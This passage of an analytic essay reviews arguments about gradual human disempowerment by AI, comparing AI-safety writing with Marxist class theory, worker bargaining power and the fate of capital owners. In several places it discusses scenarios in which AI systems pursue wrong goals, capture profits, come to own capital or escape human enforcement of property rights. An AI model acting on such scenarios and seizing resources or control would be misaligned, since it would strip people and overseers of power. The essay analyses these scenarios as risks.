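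The story also depends on AI systems having the wrong goals. The companies' software learns its goals by imitating business leaders, and ends up pursuing some mixture of profit, size and status. If it did what the shareholders wanted, they would presumably have it preserve the oxygen they need to survive. Critch's earlier post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, focuses on competition. It compares competitive pressure to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In one version of the post's story, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first, but the ending is the same. The post therefore recommends easing competitive pressure as well as fixing individual AI systems. The restaurant comparison is imperfect, because the walkers want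 to reach the restaurant and nobody wants to run out of water. Overfishing is a closer comparison, since each boat gains from catching more even though the fleet as a whole loses.

In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. This figure is his personal judgment and can't be derived from the production web story.

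### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine ask the reader to imagine an AI system in 2030 that does any junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. In their scenario, most firms would first hire fewer graduates, then stop hiring them, and then use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse for layoffs. As the systems improved, firms would replace middle managers in the same way, then senior managers, and in a few firms even the chief executive. Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement. They describe the last stage as their most speculative and list things that could slow the process, including unions, regulation and tasks that take a long time to plan and carry out.

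Drago and Laine then argue that AI turns money into a substitute for talent. Today an investor with a billion dollars still has to find gifted people and persuade them to help. If AI can do the work, the investor can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and none of them will leave to start a rival firm. Talented people without money would lose their usual way to get ahead. A rich society could therefore become static, with a family's position depending on what it owned when AI arrived. Drago and Laine sound most like socialists here, but they want to preserve capitalism, which Marx wanted to abolish, and they praise it and democracy for having produced more value for humanity than any other systems in history.

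Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. Silicon Valley firms, for example, do their engineers' laundry because the engineers bring in profits. If income comes from AI instead, the return on educating or employing people disappears, much as oil revenue lets some governments neglect their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it does not run out and could eventually replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still needs. This would break what they call the social contract, under which powerful institutions need people to sustain their power.

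They suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Tax data would be a useful early sign of changing incentives, but Norway treats its citizens very well, so this data alone cannot establish that a government has stopped caring about its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, repeats the oil comparison less carefully. It includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Drago and Laine's source describes rapidly expanding public services in Oman.

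Their economic evidence is weaker than their summary of it. Citing Korinek and Suh, they write that wages plummet "by default" in the work of economists who take AI seriously. But they also mention a scenario from the same work in which wages fall and later recover. Matthew Barnett, whom they quote at length, puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045 at about one in three.

Drago and Laine answer several objections. Some people argue that parents will always want human teachers, and they reply that the difficulty is finding someone with a reason to fund the school. Others expect AI to create so much wealth that competition stops mattering, but Drago and Laine point out that rivalry between states has sharpened lately, in the richest period in history. They accept that AI might help people coordinate better but expect it to replace workers first. They propose favoring technologies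 that make people more productive over ones that replace them, spreading control of AI widely, and strengthening democratic institutions. After a strike, Nasmyth chose machine tools that let him do without skilled men, whereas Drago and Laine hope that engineers will choose tools that make workers more productive. That may be hard if replacing people is cheaper.

### AI capability and adoption in late 2026

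In April 2025, Drago and Laine expected general substitution because of a few trends. The best models had solved 4.4% of a set of real coding problems in 2023 and 49% by the start of 2025, and the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Progress since then has largely matched these trends. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI has also proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, a field where, as Drago and Laine anticipated, clear right answers make training easier.

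Adoption is well behind capability. Customer service is an obvious place to start automating, but only about a fifth of managers in the Gartner survey of that field said they had cut staff because of AI. Drago and Laine expected capable robots to come later than AI for office work, and most physical jobs still need people. The case that AI will be able to do most work on a computer is much stronger than it was when these works appeared, but the claim that employers and governments will stop needing people is still a forecast.

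### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed criticism from within AI safety. Its main objection is that capital income would still go to human owners, so power would end up with a few people rather than with AI. A second objection is that a gradual problem leaves people time to understand the danger better and to use AI to help deal with it. A third is that the process needs AI that is good enough not to seize power but still not quite on people's side, and this condition may not last because companies would have millions of very capable AI systems working on the remaining flaws. If those systems were mostly trustworthy, they would probably fix the flaws, and if they were not, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. The post's guess is that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either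 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misbehaving AI.

Kulveit's follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, responds to the idea that future AI will solve the problem by questioning whose AI it would be. Companies and governments build the most capable systems, and weaker AI will already have changed those institutions by the time the strongest arrives. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry does not necessarily serve the citizens, or even the minister. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that well-behaved AI will be on the side of ordinary people, but it explains less convincingly why the leaders of those institutions would fail to protect themselves. The post also suggests that researchers avoid the argument because of their careers and funding, which may be true but is no evidence that the argument is right. It narrows the original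 claim by conceding that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes the best case it can for the view it criticizes. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who hand over more control get ahead of their neighbors and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. More careful people keep some wealth but become a shrinking minority. The post calls this scenario more convincing than expected. The scenario also shows how people might go along with losing control in more detail than the 2025 paper does.

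*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence from having no realistic way to regain it, and uses "permanent disempowerment" only when both are true. It adds that depending on AI need not lead to either. A population could lose most of its influence for a decade and then recover it, as people have after dictatorships. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could not recover influence lost to AI because the usual means of correction, from strikes to revolutions, depend on their being needed. This argument is plausible for a fully automated state, but much less so for the partly automated states that would come first.

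*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment on a smaller scale, examining conversations with AI for signs that it distorts a user's view of reality or leads the user away from their own values. It argues that these individual effects could add up to the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe if teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone, even though the teams' work reflected human values less well. It treats that larger kind of disempowerment as more permanent and structural, so evidence from conversations cannot confirm it directly.

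In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the rioters who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to develop differently, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to contain it.

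Jedlička is right that people will resist, and that skilled professionals may organize better than hand weavers could. His examples give less reason to expect success, since he grants that the direct impact of the early revolts was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt AI. The Hollywood writers could pressure the studios by striking because the studios still needed them to write scripts.

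## Conceptual analysis of worker power, exploitation and being unneeded

Hollywood's writers also had a union that could call them all out on strike at once. Such cases illustrate the distinction between structural and associational power drawn by Erik Olin Wright, an American sociologist who spent much of his career rebuilding Marxist class theory. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, Wright (2000) defines structural power as resulting "simply from the location of workers within the economic system". Associational power comes from organizations such as unions, parties and works councils. An engineer whom three firms want to hire has structural power without belonging to any organization. A union of cleaners whom the employer could easily replace has some associational power but little structural power.

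*Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003), a history of labor movements since 1870, further divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power when stopping their own work would halt much more of production, as when a strike at one parts plant shuts down an entire car company.

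The same change in technology can weaken workers' marketplace power and strengthen their workplace power. Early observers of the assembly line were certain it would destroy the labor movement, because it made craft skills obsolete and let employers hire people with no industrial experience. But it also let a few well-placed activists stop a whole plant, and people began to see mass production as good for unions only after American workers showed this in the 1930s. Anyone who predicts the effects of AI from lost skills alone could make the same mistake. Grigera, in *General Purpose, Specific Consequences*, objects to much writing on AI on similar grounds. He agrees that employers use AI to tighten discipline but disputes the assumption that they succeed in removing workers' chances to resist.

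### How AI substitution would affect each kind of power

AI would weaken workers' marketplace power most. An AI system that can do a job makes the skills for that job less scarce, and if it can do most jobs, unemployment rises too. The ability to live without a wage would matter more, but it depends on savings, land or public payments, which most people either lack or do not control.

Associational power would last longer in the state than in the labor market or the firm. In Wright's account, unions bargain in the labor market, works councils in the firm and parties in the state. A firm without employees has nobody to elect a works council, and unions have no labor to withhold from it. A party can still recruit people without jobs, although labor parties that rely on unions for money and members would be weaker.

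Wright also argues that strong labor movements can benefit employers. On his account, employers do best when workers are thoroughly disorganized. They do worse as workers gain power, but past a certain threshold, further gains help employers again. Strong unions can support training and bargain for cooperation, and workers with secure jobs accept new technology more readily. Most of these benefits come from people working better, so they would not matter to a firm that had replaced its workers. The exception is consumer demand, which organized labor helped to expand after the Second World War, and this benefited capitalists too.

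### Jobs that could still stop production

Workplace power might survive in a few jobs. Silver mentions docks, railways and airports in exporting countries, where small groups of workers could disrupt a whole economy. AI depends on similar places. It runs in data centers, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. The most advanced chips come from a handful of specialized plants, and ships and planes carry the equipment. As long as people work in these places, some of them could have a lot of leverage even if most other people had lost theirs.

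The workers' leverage would depend on what stopped and how quickly. A power cut stops a data center once its backup supply runs out, but many governments restrict strikes in the electricity industry. A strike at one data center would matter less if its owner could move the computing to another. A stoppage at a chip plant would delay new machines while the installed ones kept running, so it would threaten the growth of AI more than its current output. Dockworkers could hold up food and fuel as well as equipment, so they would have more leverage than people who only maintain servers.

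A small group of workers is also cheap to buy off. Suppose 50 technicians can shut down a site that earns $1 million a day. The owner could pay each an extra $1,000 a day, which would take 5% of that revenue. The technicians would do very well, but their power would help unemployed people only if the technicians chose to strike for them. Employers also have a strong reason to automate the jobs of workers who can stop everything else, as Nasmyth did after the engineers' strikes of 1851.

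### A bargaining example

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 for an employer and has a fallback of 30, which might be another job or unemployment benefits. If they reach no agreement, the employer gets nothing and the worker gets 30. An agreement therefore creates a gain of 70. If they split it equally, the worker gets 35 on top of the fallback, for a wage of 65.

Now suppose AI can do the same job for 40. The employer could then make 60 without the worker, so the two together gain only 10 by reaching an agreement. Splitting that gain equally gives a wage of 35. The worker is just as productive as before, and the employer may never install the AI.

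If AI costs 20, the employer can make 80 without the worker. That 80 and the worker's fallback of 30 add up to 110, which is more than the 100 they could produce together. No wage makes both of them better off, so the employer does not hire the worker.

As in the call-center example, *v* is output, *r* is replacement cost and *b* is the fallback. If *s* is the worker's share of the gain, the general formula for the wage is *b* + *s* × (the lower of *v* and *r*, minus *b*), provided the part in brackets is positive. Organizing raises *s*. If a union raises its members' share from half to four fifths, the results are as follows.

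| Cost of AI | Wage with an equal split | Wage with four fifths |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 65 | 86 |
| 40 | 35 | 38 |
| 20 | No job | No job |

The union is worth 21 to each worker without AI and only 3 when AI costs 40. When AI costs 20, there is no gain left to divide, so the union can't help workers by winning them a larger share.

As Marx saw, an employer cannot easily replace all its workers at once, so a union usually does more than bargain over how income is divided. The reserve army of the unemployed weakens the union's advantage, and AI that firms can copy at will could remove it.

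Workers can still affect the outcome through law or by controlling adoption. A levy of 30 for each job that AI does would raise AI's cost from 20 to 50, and workers would get the job back at a wage of 40. A ban would restore the wage of 65. *Marxist class analysis*, a chapter by Wright, explains why such rules matter even when they don't change ownership. A factory owner who must meet safety regulations and hire only union members has lost part of the control that normally comes with owning the machines. Wright calls such property rights partially "socialized".

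Controls of this kind are hard for one firm to maintain alone. If a competitor uses AI that costs 20 per job and drives the price down to 60, a firm that has promised its workers 65 per job loses 5 on each one. The controls therefore have to cover the whole industry, including foreign producers if the goods are traded internationally. Unions also have to win these controls while employers or governments still need something from them.

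The example also depends on the fallback staying at 30. If AI takes over the alternatives as well and the fallback drops to 10, the worker can compete with AI at 20 and gets the job back at a wage of 15. General substitution might therefore lead to very low wages rather than unemployment. But if food and rent cost 25, nobody can live on the wage that an employer would pay.

### Exploitation and non-exploitative oppression

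The bargaining example shows how much workers can get, but it does not show what kind of relation they have with the people on the other side. Wright uses the word exploitation for a relation that meets three conditions:

1. The exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off.
2. This happens because the exploited are shut out of certain productive resources, such as land or machinery.
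3. Shutting them out benefits the exploiters by letting them appropriate the labor of the exploited.

If a relation meets the first two conditions but not the third, Wright calls it non-exploitative economic oppression. The better-off still gain at the expense of the others but do not need them.

Wright's example is European settlement in North America and southern Africa, where settlers gained by taking land from the people who lived there. In South Africa, settlers then depended on the labor of the people they had dispossessed, at first as tenant farmers and farm laborers and later as mineworkers. Settlers in North America did not rely on Native Americans' labor, so when Native Americans resisted, the settlers could pursue genocide without losing a workforce. Wright remarks that employers may want workers to be obedient, but it would make no sense for them to want their workers dead.

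The contrast between Native Americans and Black South Africans is slightly oversimplified. The fur trade and the Spanish missions in California relied on Native American labor, and South Africa needed Black workers, but its governments denied them political rights for most of the twentieth century. Being needed did much more to protect people from extermination than from brutality.

*Marxist class analysis* gives a reason why being needed should protect workers. Because people are "conscious agents, not robots", they always keep some control over how hard they work. Employers therefore have to pay for supervisors and surveillance, or win workers' consent with promotions and secure jobs. Exploited workers can impose these costs as long as someone wants their effort. A group that only wants others out of the way has much less reason to seek their consent.

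### Whether AI would turn one relation into the other

The AI disempowerment argument can look like a prediction that most people will move from the position of South African mineworkers to that of Native Americans. Kulveit and colleagues also use Indigenous peoples in North America as a comparison, but they are referring to those peoples' marginal position today, not the killing Wright describes.

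AI that could replace human work generally would remove Wright's third condition, because the owners would no longer live off other people's labor. Marxists could object that AI companies would still live off the labor of the people who made the text and pictures their models learned from. That may be a good argument for paying those people, but it gives them little leverage. A writer can refuse to supply new scripts but would need a court's help to withdraw one that a model has already learned from.

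The second condition would hold if a small group owned the AI systems, the land and the power stations, and everyone else had no claim on them. People who held shares in these things, or had a secure income from a public fund that held such shares, would not be shut out in the same way. Wright notes that a universal basic income large enough for a decent life would weaken the link between what people own and what they get.

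It is much less clear whether the first condition would hold. If the disadvantaged group had vanished overnight, a mine owner in Johannesburg would have been ruined, while a settler on the Great Plains would have had the land without a fight. Owners of AI who wanted the farmland and electricity that other people were using would gain from those people's disappearance, as the settler would have. If the owners already had all the resources they wanted, the disappearance would make no difference to them. The others would then be unneeded without being oppressed in Wright's sense, and might even live well on charity. But if the owners were taxed to pay for everyone else's income, they would be richer with fewer people to support.

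The move from exploitation to oppression therefore describes Drago and Laine's scenario fairly well, at least if land and energy are scarce. It doesn't describe a future in which AI systems control the resources and their former owners are as powerless as everyone else, because Wright's concepts describe conflicts of interest between groups of people, and in that future no group of people benefits at another's expense.

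Even where it fits, the move would leave Marxist class analysis in an odd position. Wright sums up class analysis in general with two claims, that what you have determines what you get and that it determines what you have to do to get it. The first claim would be truer than ever in an economy where all income came from property. But Wright says that exploitation is what makes class analysis distinctively Marxist, and there would be hardly any left. His theory includes unneeded people, but it places them outside the exploitative relation that gives Marx's workers their power.

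### Boggs, Willhelm and Frase

Some left-wing writers described people as unneeded well before the current debate about AI. James Boggs, a Black autoworker in Detroit, did so in his 1963 pamphlet *The American Revolution*. He forecast that America was "headed toward full unemployment, not full employment" and expected automation to create "outsiders" who could not get a foothold anywhere in the labor force, according to a review on the history site Bunk.

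In *The Negro and Cybernation*, Boggs (1966) argues that white Americans had moved up by leaving their worst jobs, houses and schools to Black Americans, whom he compares to scavengers. Cybernation, or automation run by computers, was now eliminating those jobs, which left Black workers still at the bottom, "but on the outside rather than on the inside". Boggs expected computers to take over more and more technical work too, making educated white workers obsolete in turn. He belonged to the group behind the Ad Hoc Committee's memorandum *The Triple Revolution* (1964), which describes Black Americans as the hardest hit of the groups "being exiled from the economy by cybernation".

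Boggs anticipated the disempowerment argument's central idea, that a group can lose its economic role altogether, but he drew a hopeful conclusion from it. He thought owners could not control people outside production as they had controlled their workers, so the "have-nots" would be free to use their political power. Black Americans were also entering teaching and the civil service, where he expected the important decisions about the use of technology to be made. If a company invented equipment that could replace most of General Motors' workforce, he wrote, the main question would be how those people were to live, which was a political question. He did not explain why owners who no longer needed the have-nots would have to give in to them. He was also too confident about the technology. In the same decade, the League of Revolutionary Black Workers complained that Detroit's car plants made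 one Black worker do the work of two white men, a very old form of exploitation.

In *Who needs the Negro?*, the sociologist Sidney Willhelm (1970) argued that automation was making Black workers useless to the white employers who had once exploited them. He returned to the subject sixteen years later in *The Economic Demise of Blacks in America*, asking in the subtitle whether this was "a prelude to genocide". Willhelm saw more clearly than Boggs that being unneeded could be dangerous, and his worry is close to the one Wright's settler example raises. But he was writing about one group in a society that still needed plenty of workers. Employers who hire white applicants over Black ones can make Black workers look unnecessary without any new machines, so high Black unemployment is weak evidence that automation had made anyone's labor useless.

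Peter Frase, an American socialist writer, extended the idea to most of humanity. In a 2011 essay and a 2016 book, both called *Four Futures*, he assumes extensive automation and considers four outcomes, which combine equality or hierarchy with abundance or scarcity. He calls the combination of hierarchy and scarcity exterminism. A review in the New Statesman quotes his warning that automation makes most people "superfluous from the standpoint of the ruling elite", and adds that drones and "killer robots" could let individuals distance themselves from future genocides. Scarcity plays the same role here as Wright's first condition, because it gives the rich a reason to want other people gone, which they would lack under hierarchy with abundance.

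Frase comes closest of the three to the AI safety writers, since his superfluous people belong to no particular race or trade. But he offers scenarios rather than forecasts, and his elite stays in control of its machines. He also objects to the idea that robots simply take people's jobs. In the Truthout interview *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, he points out that workers have always responded to automation by demanding shorter hours, higher wages and, more recently, a basic income. Like Boggs, he leaves open whether those demands would still have force once nobody needed the workers.

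Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, doubts that people should worry about exterminism. Working hours rose sharply in the first industrial revolution, and he expects automation to lengthen them again as people compete with machines to earn a living. He concedes that exterminism would become a serious possibility if machines could replace people completely and reproduce as cheaply as people do, but he thought such machines were at least a hundred years away. That estimate now looks far too long for machines that do computer work, though it is harder to judge for machines that could also repair a roof and build copies of themselves.

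### Power without a job

People also have power as carers, consumers, voters and potential rebels. In the bargaining example, when AI costs 20, this power does not make the worker worth hiring again, but it could protect the fallback of 30, which would then be the worker's whole income.

Care is the hardest of these to replace, since many people want a human to look after their children or sit with them when they are ill. Feminist Marxists have long argued that employers depend on unpaid care too, because it raises the next generation of workers and keeps the present one fed and rested. That dependence would end if employers stopped needing workers. People would still need one another, but a strike by carers would then mostly hurt people with as little power as the carers. Rich households might still pay for human care, but if millions of people were competing for those jobs, most carers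 would have little marketplace power.

Boggs expected owners to exploit consumers once they could no longer exploit workers, which would mean that owners still needed people as consumers. A boycott can hurt a company that sells to the public, but it would do little to companies that mostly sold to one another, as in Critch and Russell's production web. People whose only income is a government payment also can't spend more than the government gives them.

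A stronger reply is that people can have political power through their votes even if they aren't needed at work. Retired people in many democracies do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and their governments still depend on taxpayers and officials. Silver also gives some support to the view that people gained political rights partly because they were needed. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, rivalry between the great powers made workers essential as soldiers and in war industries, and governments expanded workers' rights to secure their loyalty. That history doesn't show that governments would take the rights back once the need had passed, since courts, parties and habits can preserve a right long after the reason for granting it is gone.

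People do not need jobs to threaten violence. If riots would cost the owners of AI 20 a year, the owners should be willing to pay up to 20 a year to prevent them, whether or not the rioters are economically useful. Native Americans fought settlers for generations, and some won treaties, which the United States later broke. The threat is weaker if the guards are not human. If automated weapons cut the expected damage from riots to 5 a year, the owners have no reason to offer more than that.

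## Whether owners of capital would keep their power

Writers on AI disagree about whether owners of capital would keep their power once machines did most of the work. Some expect today's owners to become richer and harder to dislodge than any earlier elite. Others expect owners to lose power along with everyone else, either because businesses run by AI outgrow them or because they become too weak to defend their property. Automated guards protect the owners of AI only while the guards obey them. Marxist accounts of automation have a winning class, so the AI disempowerment argument resembles them much more closely if owners keep their power.

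### Fortunes that never fade

In late 2024, before writing *The Intelligence Curse* with Drago, Laine argued that AI would make existing wealth matter more than ever. Until now, talent has often beaten money. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000 and founded his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before SpaceX began, yet SpaceX is far ahead. Laine expected talent to lose this advantage once people with money could copy AI at will. Laine also cited the history book *The Great Leveler*, which argues that only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have greatly reduced inequality. Laine's best case resembles a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well.

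A reply to Laine on the blog Astral Codex Ten restates the mechanism. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return. A family with $10 million and a family with $100,000 both get richer, but the first stays 100 times as rich as the second.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the wealth gap to widen instead, because the rich save more of their income and have access to better investments. If a richer family's wealth grows 12% a year and a poorer family's grows 8%, a ratio of about 100 to 1 becomes about 600 to 1 after 50 years. The economist Thomas Piketty made a similar argument about capitalism in general, but Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. Extra machines were of little use without more workers to operate them, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell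 and wages rose. With robots that need no workers, accumulating capital would no longer have this effect.

Trammell and Patel point out that an automated economy would start with unequal ownership of capital. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would contribute almost nothing to an automated economy. Many of the fastest-growing AI firms are private and closed to small investors. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality might settle at about 0.95 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person gets all the income. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

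New founders have regularly grown richer than the holders of old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down." They propose a steep tax on capital, which a democracy might accept more readily once it no longer had to reward hard work. But robot factories can be built anywhere, so the tax would need cooperation between countries with strong reasons to compete for them. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that their essay conflates several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The objection is reasonable, and the size of the wealth gap does depend on the answers, but it matters less to who wins, because the winners own capital in every version.

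A Marxist would recognize most of this, although the owners would no longer live off anyone's labor.

### Landowners and factory owners

Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital in almost every society and controlled its politics. Within 100 to 200 years, landowners had become minor figures in the new economy, even though they had seemed well placed to make the huge investments that factories, canals and railways needed. Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people who expect to live as shareholders in an AI economy could lose their position in the same way. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared owners of capital to the English aristocracy in an interview with Wilbin. He added that kings had once owned everything and ended up as figureheads.

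Beren's explanation is that landowners held the wrong kind of capital and could not buy a share of everything new. Most of the growth came from firms that did not exist yet, and many of those firms expanded using their own profits instead of landowners' money. Landowners also misjudged what their land was worth to industry. They knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly all the surplus, but they did not know how much a mill owner could earn from the same land. Suppose a field was worth £10 a year to the best farmer and £100 to a mill owner. A landowner who charged the mill owner £15 would have been pleased, and the mill owner would have kept £85. AI agents that understood a new industry better than their investors could keep part of the gains in the same way and build up capital of their own.

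When Beren reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich. Another replied that this counts only the families that survived, and gave the French royals and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples. A third reader raised a more serious objection. The industrialists who displaced the aristocracy worked for themselves, whereas AI that reliably served its owners would be like a generation of industrialists devoted to making aristocrats richer. In that case, the aristocrats would probably have kept most of their wealth.

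The real disagreement is that Trammell and Patel treat an AI entrepreneur as property, while Beren treats it as a party to the deal with its own interests. Beren concedes that companies have little direct economic reason to build AI agents that pursue their own ends, but expects some to appear anyway through mistakes, hostile people or companies gradually giving them more freedom. The aristocracy's decline can't show which view is right, because the landowners lost to other people, as they do in Marx's own account of how the bourgeoisie rose. The closest precedent for owners losing to their own property is a slave revolt such as Haiti's, but slaves were people who had every reason to want their freedom.

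### An example of dilution

Suppose half of a country's wealth is in businesses that people direct and half is in businesses that AI runs. Human-directed wealth grows 5% a year and AI-run wealth grows 20%. After 20 years the human-directed half is 2.65 times its original size and the AI-run half is about 38 times its original size. The human-directed share of the total has fallen from 50% to about 6.5%. After *t* years it is

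1 / (1 + (1.20 / 1.05)^*t*).

The people who direct the slower businesses are richer than they were, but they direct a very small part of the economy.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates. If human-directed wealth grew 15% a year, its share after 20 years would still be 30%. The example also assumes that the gap lasts for two decades, although a sector growing that fast might run short of electricity or land. Finally, it assumes that nobody moves money from the slow businesses to the fast ones, which investors would want to do.

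More importantly, the 6.5% measures who directs the wealth, which may differ from who owns it. If people hold all the shares in the AI-run businesses and courts enforce their claims, people still own 100% of the country's wealth. A passive shareholder in the fast sector earns 20% a year without understanding it. The aristocrats could have escaped in the same way if they had been able to buy shares in every mill.

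Owners' share of wealth also depends on how much they save. Suppose AI systems did somehow own half of the fast sector and reinvested all their returns, while human owners spent a quarter of theirs. Human wealth would then grow 15% a year while the AI systems' wealth grew 20%, and the human share of the sector would fall from half to 30% in 20 years. Trammell and Patel predict that the future will belong to whoever saves most, which might well be AI systems if they could own property.

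Beren argues that even a small loss to newcomers would eventually dilute the original owners, because a loss of 1% compounds with each round. The speed depends on the share of profits lost. Suppose people initially own all of an economy that grows 20% a year, with all profits reinvested. If AI systems keep 1% of the profits from human-owned capital each year, people still own about 97% of the wealth after 20 years. If AI systems keep half, people own about 18%. Beren guesses that established owners today capture less than half of the value that growth creates. But much of the rest goes to founders and employees who insist on a stake, which AI systems might not do.

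Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with who makes the decisions. They expect AI to choose investments, suppliers and new staff, and they expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind. AI would make these decisions too fast and on too large a scale for owners to check. They also say that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves," but don't explain how this could happen under laws that let only people and organizations own things. A company with a compliant human director might be one way around such laws.

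Models can hide this gap. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, divides capital into human-owned and AGI-owned parts and measures the "power shift" as the share of all income that goes to AGI labor and capital. In the simplest version of the model, fixed exponents determine that share. If the exponents are 0.3 for human labor, 0.3 for AGI labor and 0.2 for each kind of capital, AGI gets half of all income however many machines there are, and power shifts only if the modeler changes the exponents. The model also assumes that AGI owns capital, so it can't show that human owners would lose power.

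### Property that people cannot defend

Passive owners escape dilution only if somebody enforces their claims. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) consider what would happen if people could not assert ownership over very intelligent machines. They point out that property owners have not always been the cleverest people, and that owners could threaten to switch off the computers. But if the gap in intelligence became too large, they think people might be no better at enforcing their rights against machines than a two-year-old would be against adults.

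In this scenario, AI systems act for themselves and use what they earn to make more AI systems. At first people gain from trading with them. Later, as the AI systems multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy, and people's real incomes fall. The human population could shrink without anyone starving, because people who can't afford space and schooling for children may decide to have fewer.

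Korinek and Stiglitz suggest protecting people by forbidding them to sell the scarce things they own. They think people would be tempted to sell because AI systems may be more patient and may earn more from the same resources. Suppose a plot of land brings in $100 a year. An owner who discounts the future at 10% a year values it at $1,000, and a more patient buyer who discounts at 4% values it at $2,500. Both would gain from a sale at $1,500, but the owner's grandchildren would not inherit the land. A ban on such sales would create what they call a human "reservation."

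Korinek and Stiglitz admit in a footnote that the plan works only if the AI systems don't use their power to cancel the property rights. The plan therefore protects people from making bad bargains, and perhaps from rising prices, but not from a stronger party that ignores the law, as the United States did when it broke many of its treaties with Native Americans.

Trammell and Patel argue that a stronger party might still have to listen to a weaker one, because power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. They add that a society might deliberately keep some of that destructive power widely spread. In a comment on their essay, a co-author of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper replies that a biological weapon threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. If such threats did work, the state would have a reason to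 keep fewer people around or control them more tightly. The reply is convincing about biological weapons, but sabotaging power lines would disrupt machines more, at least while people can still reach the lines.

Property has always depended on other people. A shareholder's claim has value because clerks record it, judges uphold it and police enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states' need for human officials has protected ordinary citizens, and it has protected owners too. A billionaire gets richer by replacing workers with AI, but if the state replaces its judges and police with AI, the billionaire may end up depending on the same machines as everyone else. Owners would be better placed than workers only if the machines obeyed them, or obeyed a government they could influence.

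### Capital without capitalists

Marxists have their own reasons to doubt that owners are in charge. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx writes that he deals with individuals only as the "personifications" of economic categories, and he later describes the capitalist as capital personified. He means that competition largely decides what an owner has to do. A shirtmaker who enjoys the profits instead of buying the new machine will lose the business to competitors. Blix and Glimmer make the same point with the example of an oil executive who is not free to want less profit.

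Marx did not suggest that a machine could be a capitalist, though treating the capitalist as a role perhaps allows for it. His capitalists are people who live well on surplus value, share an interest in keeping wages down and call on the state for help. He used "personification" to describe owners who cannot change the direction of the system but benefit greatly from it. He also thought that capital could not grow without living labor, which raises the separate question of whether machines can create value.

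Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff took the idea much further in *Inhuman Power* (2019). According to the publisher, the book argues that AI is "an ultimate weapon for capital" that will make humanity obsolete or turn it into a species of enhanced wage workers unless a communist revolution prevents this. The book came out more than five years before the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper.

According to Khreiche's (2020) review, the book by Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors criticizes writers on the left who play AI down by pointing to the hidden workers who clean its data and correct its mistakes. It also criticizes those who welcome AI as a technology that socialists could take over and use for everyone's benefit. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors agree that companies exaggerate automation to frighten workers and that AI still relies on cheap human labor, but they say its developers are aiming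 for "unprecedented independence from labour." Data cleaners and data scientists may both be training their own replacements. The book compares AI to railways and electricity, which became part of the equipment that every business relies on.

The book's third chapter considers AGI, and the review quotes its suggestion that AGI might treat humanity "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital." On this reading, owners would be as obsolete as their workers because they are also human. Khreiche describes AGI as largely fictional, which was a fairer description in 2020 than it is now.

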